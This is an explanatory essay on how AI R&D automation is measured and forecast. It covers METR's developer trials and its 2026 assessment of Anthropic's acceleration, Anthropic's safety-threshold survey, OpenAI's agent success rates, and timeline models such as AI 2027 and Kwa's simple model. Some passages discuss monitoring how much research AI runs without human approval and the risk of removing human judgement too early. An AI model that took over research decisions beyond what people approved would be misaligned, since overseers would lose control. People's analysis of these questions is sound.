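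The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which doesn't always agree with Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation for the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other work by agents, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding is more useful for starting a feedback loop. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's index for its November estimate but cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

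### Timing people and asking them

Both measures so far test AI working alone. Researchers could also measure how much AI helps the people who use it, which is closer to what the milestones describe. Kokotajlo would prefer this to time horizons. He argues that if researchers had run a good study of coding speed every six months for the past few years, forecasters could extrapolate to the date when AI makes every engineer ten times as productive.

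METR ran the best-known study of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a reduction of 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times remains important, because most evidence about productivity inside AI companies still comes from asking people.

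Follow-up data that METR (2026) discussed in February pointed towards a speed-up, but it was hard to measure. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so leaving them out makes it look less useful than it is. The trial needs people who will work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI improves.

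Surveys don't have this recruitment problem. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR gave two reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group, and an early look at what people had produced suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

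Even an accurate measure of one person's productivity would not show how much faster a whole company works. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the rest thinking, meeting and waiting for results. If AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could at most double the number of projects finished, provided that each project still needed the same amount of other work. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to interpret the rapid growth in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. When code becomes easier to produce, people test more ideas, including ones they would previously have dropped, so the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of good results. Kwa presents this as his own view, and others at METR disagree.

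### A survey as a safety test

In February 2026, Anthropic relied on a survey for a much more consequential judgement, which was whether it could show that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based its case mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

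In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so if all 16 had thought there was a 45% chance, they would have given the same answer as if they had all thought it was impossible.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Its title and introduction stated that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

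Five employees initially gave an answer higher than "<50%". Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only with people who had given alarming answers could bias the result. One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR's original review objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no".

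METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though for other reasons. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a scientific field. Evidence from public use comes only after release, so a company can't get it for a model that it uses only internally.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had looked for the wrong danger sign. Progress might become much faster before research is fully automated, if AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the research direction. In that case, every employee could still truthfully answer "no" to the survey question about replacing a researcher outright.

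### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would not depend so heavily on any one test or survey. For some of them, researchers could give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, and compare the results. This would be a small-scale version of the experiment needed to test for parity. If the mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing something, but if AI alone did as well, they might not be. Chan and colleagues warn that the result would depend on the tasks chosen and the skill of the people. Another indicator is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score, which should get steeper if AI is speeding up the search for better methods.

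Other indicators come from a company's accounts and staff records. If AI takes over research work, spending on computing power should rise relative to spending on people, and more of that computing power should go to running AI models inside the company. The number of researchers might fall. These figures are fairly easy to collect, but they could all change for other reasons. A company might spend more on chips because it is training a larger model, or hire more researchers because AI has made each one more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together.

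The indicators most relevant to human feedback in the wide sense describe what people still decide:

- a list of the actions that AI systems may take without a person's approval;
- a survey, after each major decision, of what part AI played in it, such as in setting research priorities or starting a large training run;
- software that records how researchers divide their time, including how much of it they spend checking AI's work;
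- the share of AI-produced code and analysis that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it.

If a company let AI start expensive experiments without approval, and its researchers spent little time reviewing the results, it would have removed much of the human judgement from its research, regardless of how its models scored on benchmarks. It might also have done so too early. Chan and colleagues say it would be a serious warning if AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects rose together.

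Outsiders can estimate only a few of these figures, such as the number of researchers and the rough use of computing power. Epoch AI hopes that repeated ratings of its list of research tasks could also show how the share AI can do changes over time. Companies would have to cooperate to provide the remaining figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that they report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined across the industry.

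The November assessment of Anthropic shows what outside evaluators can do with access to internal data, and what the public may still not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the best evidence about whether the point is near will often be the most dangerous to publish.

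### Could better evidence settle the disagreement?

Even with full access, people might draw opposite conclusions. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues reported that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

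These views rested on different pictures of how research works. In one, AI does a growing share of the research, leading to Good's intelligence explosion. In a variation, automation goes just as far but the gains are too small to keep the process going. In another, a few tasks that are hard to automate, such as inventing whole research programmes or running data centres, hold back everything else. People may also keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so that progress is fast but still needs them.

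For now, all of these pictures predict much the same thing, that AI will do more of the work each year. Their predictions diverge only when a serious bottleneck appears or fails to appear. Until then, as Toner and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the bottlenecks are absent or just haven't taken effect yet.

Each side can also explain away evidence against its forecast. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could attribute this to limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could attribute it to poor software and predict that the models would soon catch up. Similarly, when AI automates more research tasks, one person sees the start of an acceleration and another sees AI running out of easy tasks.

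This is a good reason to doubt that more benchmark results will bring the two sides into agreement, but some observations would count against particular views. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking what researchers do after AI takes over part of their job. If they keep moving on to new kinds of work that are hard to automate, that supports the view that people will remain necessary, whereas a company no longer finding such work for them would be evidence against it. But AI might replace researchers faster than the company changes its hiring, so employment figures could lag well behind.

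Toner and colleagues also sort research tasks into four ascending levels: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they propose measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next. A forecaster could then use the first two intervals to guess the third.

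## How much AI research do AI systems do today?

AI systems already do much of the daily work of AI research, but people still decide what to work on and make the most important contributions. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In the same month, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

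### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to go public. METR's team worked there from 12 August to 29 October, as Infobae reported, and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mainly to analyse data.

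According to Zvi, who quotes METR's report at length, the team could see test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers helped collect and analyse the data. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and its unreleased models.

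METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own capabilities index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this against other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

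The public can't see all of this acceleration, because part of it appears only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. Zvi notes that someone looking only at the released models could still argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump.

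Causes other than AI could also explain the faster pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

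Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

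The poll result could be accurate even if projects overall went only twice as fast. If people did 55% of the work on a project 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed, the project would take about half as long.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put METR's conclusion more bluntly in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

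METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as too little data, too little computing power for training or experiments, or a lack of better algorithms. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, and warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and was not confident in its final view. Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version, so outside experts can't check whether METR missed one.

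### How solid is the doubling?

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have understated how good its older models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

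Infobae notes that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the period METR used for comparison, so a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR itself warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Choosing a research direction is a very messy task, and one of the last that people would have to hand over to AI.

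Other critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main reason. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the acceleration visible to the public came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company behind its competitors can copy methods they have shown to work, so it may slow down once it catches up. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because METR ruled out only training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

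The 80% figure is the least certain of METR's main numbers. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved over the past year without AI, so METR had to infer it from the timing of the acceleration and from what it could rule out. The evidence that Anthropic accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

### The missing evidence

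METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. In exchange, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the removed material, which METR describes as most of its best evidence, includes forecasts of future models' scores.

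Readers therefore have METR's judgement but only part of the basis for it. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Mother Jones also reports criticism of METR's independence, since Anthropic decides how much METR may see, whereas a bank examiner doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill for access.

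McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity as well as the danger of helping other developers go faster, and said Anthropic was still weighing the arguments for and against. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

Zvi thinks METR's account implies that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers of the full report might therefore be more worried but no more certain.

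An earlier Anthropic report shows how much a public version can leave out. In the version published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

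There is almost no practical difference between a figure of 1.97 and one of 2, but 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

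### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from other inputs such as computing power. Because the baseline is the fastest earlier rate, the threshold is harder to reach than a doubling of the average pace.

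On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amended version of the company's share prospectus and could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic wrote that it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

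The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. The prospectus statement rests on a forecast by the best-informed people, but they haven't published their evidence or said which models they have in mind.

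A model would also meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, a criterion closer to the full automation of research. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

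### What the companies count

The largest figures that companies publish about automation usually measure how much AI produces. Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase. The typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A calculation by Thomas Kwa, summarised in METR's *Notes*, implies that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

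In one internal test, Anthropic has each new model speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model called Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Such work is among the easiest in AI research to check automatically, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI chooses research directions. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an audit, within days of filing to sell shares.

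Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude still does this work under human supervision, so "leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index supports the claim that AI's role is growing quickly, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the research would continue without people.

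OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave more detailed estimates. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents with that success rate could be very useful, but someone would have to check all their work. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

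At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Cotra's parity milestone is the point at which a company would lose more progress without its AI than without its people. At parity, the answer about staff would have to be close to 100%. The survey covered only coding agents and recorded opinions, but it suggests that OpenAI's researchers don't think the company is near parity.

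### What agents do when nobody helps

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested something closer to a whole research project by giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Two projects are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the result fits the companies' own reports, in which agents do best at engineering and people judge what makes good research.

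Agents can also fall short on ordinary code. In March, METR reported that maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the fixes recent agents had written for it, even though all of the fixes had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A company that relied on the tests alone would think its agents were much better than they were.

Naam makes the most detailed argument that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' tasks to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capabilities indices and METR's time horizons were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

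Part of the gap was predictable, because METR's task times come from people who are new to each project. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a factor of ten. He attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work, which benchmark designers tend to leave out because they need tasks that a program can grade.

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted, but OpenAI reports that success on longer tasks has risen sharply. METR's formula for time horizons can show how both might be true. The last two rows of the table come from fitting that formula to OpenAI's success rates, assuming the tasks in each group take three and six hours, respectively.

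| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. This calculation is rough because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but the October figure is close to the one Naam obtained from fuller data.

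The workplace figures may understate how much the agents have improved, because researchers probably give better agents harder tasks, including some they used to do themselves. The success rate can then stay flat while the agents do more difficult work. A benchmark doesn't have this problem because its tasks stay the same. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over, but it is weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving.

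### How a doubling fits with weak autonomy

An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if a person can quickly tell when it has failed. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, or 300 hours in total. The researcher gives each one to an agent and spends 20 minutes explaining it and checking the result, which adds up to about 33 hours for all 100. If the agent succeeds at 46, the researcher does the other 54 by hand, which takes 162 hours. The total is about 195 hours instead of 300, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. With a success rate of 79%, as in OpenAI's monitoring tasks, it would go about three times as fast.

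A mix of such tasks could easily double a researcher's speed, though the whole company might speed up by more or less than that.

Without the researcher, the same agents would achieve very little. They would fail more than half of the three-hour tasks, and nobody would know which ones. Research steps also depend on one another. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and the agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would complete all five about 2% of the time. With a person fixing each failure before the next step, the success rate would rise to nearly 100%.

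METR's doubling therefore measures how much faster people work with AI, and does not mean that half the work is automated. The speed-up can keep growing for some time while people remain in charge. If the agents in the example never failed, the researcher would still spend 33 hours explaining and checking, and the work would go nine times as fast as by hand. To go faster than that, the company would have to cut the time its people spend instructing the agents and judging the results.

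## How do forecasters turn a trend into a date?

The simplest method is to measure how fast something is growing, choose the value it has to reach, and assume the growth will continue. Forecasters of AI research automation have mostly used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. More complicated forecasting models also estimate how much AI will speed up its own development, but they still need a starting point, a growth rate and a target.

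### Extending the line

When something doubles at regular intervals, the waiting time is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value)

where the logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose that AI will be able to take over research when its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings.

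The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put it at 89 days for the period since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The table shows the wait in years at each rate for this target and two others.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
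| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 160,000 hours (80 working years) | 13.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, the earliest of these dates is the start of 2027 and the latest is spring 2033. Every date uses the same measurements and assumes steady growth, so different theories about how AI research works don't explain the six-year spread. Kokotajlo's uncertainty about the horizon an automated coder needs runs from one month to a hundred years, which is slightly wider than the range of targets used here.

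An error in the target or the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If the target is ten times too high, the forecast includes 3.3 extra doublings, which take about ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI was 33 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates. Starting from that lower value adds five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest rate.

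A mistake in the doubling time is more serious, because the whole wait doubles if the trend is half as fast. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly than those on benchmarks. If so, the error in these forecasts gets larger every year.

Estimates of the doubling time have changed quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress in 2025, which might have taken the horizon to eight hours by August, but it had reached only a little over two hours. Five months later, METR calculated the 89-day figure using a revised set of tasks and several newer models. Using 89 days instead of 135 brings the date for a 2,000-hour horizon forward by more than ten months.

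Neither a short period nor a long one is clearly the right choice. A short period picks up real changes in how companies train their models, but it contains so few models that one unusually good release can change the slope. A long period produces a steadier slope but gives weight to years when training worked differently.

### What if each doubling is easier than the last?

The best-known forecast to go beyond steady doubling is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In its scenario, AI research speeds up sharply during 2027. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario, AI agents become good enough at coding to boost research that year, AI passes human level in the middle of the year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

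The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon, but assumed that AI would make research somewhat faster even before it became superhuman and, in some simulations, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering, then added guesses about how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work.

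The 10% assumption has a large effect. If the next doubling takes time T and each later one takes k times as long as the one before it, then n doublings take

wait = T × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

Suppose that the next doubling takes 131 days and that the horizon is 16 hours, as before.

| Each doubling takes | Years to 2,000 hours | Years to 160,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (k = 0.9) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
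| the same time (k = 1) | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 10% more time than the last (k = 1.1) | 3.4 | 9.1 |

When k is 0.9, an infinite number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first one. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years, and passes every finite target before then.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. His main objection was that such a curve shoots up to infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. Under the formula, an AI system with a horizon of one minute, about a thousand times shorter than 16 hours, would reach 2,000 hours in 3.0 years, compared with 1.9 years for a system that starts at 16 hours. If doublings took a constant 131 days, the lower start would delay it by 3.6 years. A forecaster who assumes that doublings get easier can therefore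 be badly wrong about current AI without changing the date much.

titotal also argued that the evidence for this kind of curve was weak. When he ran the model backwards, its treatment of the speed-ups from early AI implied a history that fitted METR's measurements poorly. He also found that a graph the team had shared to illustrate its forecast did not show a curve the model had actually produced.

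Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecast, accepted several of these criticisms, including the one about the graph, and corrected the model. He defended the idea that doublings get easier. He argued that someone who can carry out a one-year project needs to learn little more to carry out a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new skills. He also argued that a curve that reaches infinity isn't absurd, because an AI system that could do tasks of any length would by definition have an infinite horizon.

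That is a good reason to expect doublings to get easier eventually. But forecasters can't work out from it when that will start, or whether each doubling will take 10% or 2% less time than the one before, and the date depends on those numbers. titotal's criticism is therefore strongest as an objection to the forecast's precision, and it doesn't show that steady doubling is more likely.

### The AI Futures Model

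In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old calculation with the AI Futures Model. Running the model many times with different values for its 33 parameters produces a distribution of dates.

1. The forecaster enters estimates of how fast an AI company's computing power and human workforce will grow.
2. The model multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the software to get effective compute, which stands for how capable the best AI is.
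3. The forecaster decides how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. METR's trend then gives the amount of effective compute that corresponds to this horizon.
4. As effective compute rises towards that amount, AI takes over a growing share of coding. Faster coding means faster research, research makes the software more efficient, and more efficient software raises effective compute again.
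5. Once AI does all the coding, improvements in its "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, drive most of the further speed-up. This leads to the superhuman AI researcher.

The model limits the benefit of partial automation in the fourth step. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI can't do delay the rest. Faster coding also helps less when researchers lack the computing power to run their experiments.

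The third step causes the most trouble because it includes the same question about doublings that titotal raised. The doubling difficulty growth factor works like k in the formula above, but applies to effective compute instead of time. At 0.9, each doubling of the horizon needs 90% as much growth in effective compute as the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

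The effect is probably so large because the model assumes that computing power will grow more slowly after about 2030. If harder doublings delay the automated coder past that date, every remaining doubling also takes longer because effective compute is rising more slowly.

METR's data aren't enough to determine the value of this parameter. The measured horizons fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale fairly well, but they also fit curves that bend slightly up or down. The line and the curves differ little over the period METR has measured, but they differ enormously by the time they reach horizons of many years.

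### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's response was to leave out time horizons altogether. His model has eight parameters and two equations. The first describes how fast the software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of change. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half of them, the same staff can put twice as much effort into each of the rest, and if it can do 99%, they can put in a hundred times as much. This is why the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponent α reduces the effect, because adding labour brings diminishing returns. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundred times as much labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. The exponent ζ does the same for computing power.

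The last exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once software is a hundred times as efficient, the same percentage growth takes ten times as much research.

The second equation turns capability into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. Across Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 for the share of automated tasks to rise from 50% to 73%.

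A rough calculation shows where Kwa's date comes from. Near the middle of his range, effective compute has to grow about 17 times to go from 50% to 73%, and about half a million times to go from 50% to 99%. He assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, it takes 5.1 years to grow half a million times. The lowest and highest values in his range give 2.7 and 7.5 years.

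Kwa's median for 99% automation is late 2032, though another passage of the note gives mid-2032. This is later than the rough calculation suggests, mainly because he assumes that AI could do only 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that computing power will grow more slowly after 2029. Software also gets harder to improve as it gets better, and automation only partly makes up for this.

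Three of the assumptions are deliberately conservative: AI progress never becomes easier, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and more of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. Kwa still concluded that any reasonable model would predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it down. When he varied the parameters one at a time, β and v changed the date most. Only a high β combined with slow automation pushed it past 2036.

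This is useful evidence that early dates don't depend on doublings getting easier, but weaker evidence that late dates are unlikely. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, and he describes his parameter values as educated guesses, based partly on other timelines models. His ranges also have hard limits, so the simulations leave out worlds where the last few tasks are far harder to automate than he supposes. He thought testing the model on earlier years probably wasn't feasible, because AI did very little research before 2025.

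The 99% in his forecast also leaves some work for people. That work could be routine approvals or choosing what to research, and the equations are the same in either case.

### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

Kwa suggested that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would predict the date better than time horizons. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters made such estimates their preferred method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

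Their simple version needs three numbers: how many times faster AI makes coding today, how quickly that advantage is growing, and how large it will be when the automated coder arrives. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

wait = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20. The benefit, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, and that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Adding 21 months to August 2026 puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

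The target now matters much less than it did with time horizons. The full AI Futures Model has a median final speed-up of 32, and using that instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. But the forecast is now very sensitive to the current speed-up, which researchers measure badly. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from METR's February trial data, which probably understate the benefit. If 1.04 were correct, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030. In an April survey, Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027.

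The doubling time also comes largely from staff surveys. According to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the benefit (the speed-up minus 1) doubled about every two months. They lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was well above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

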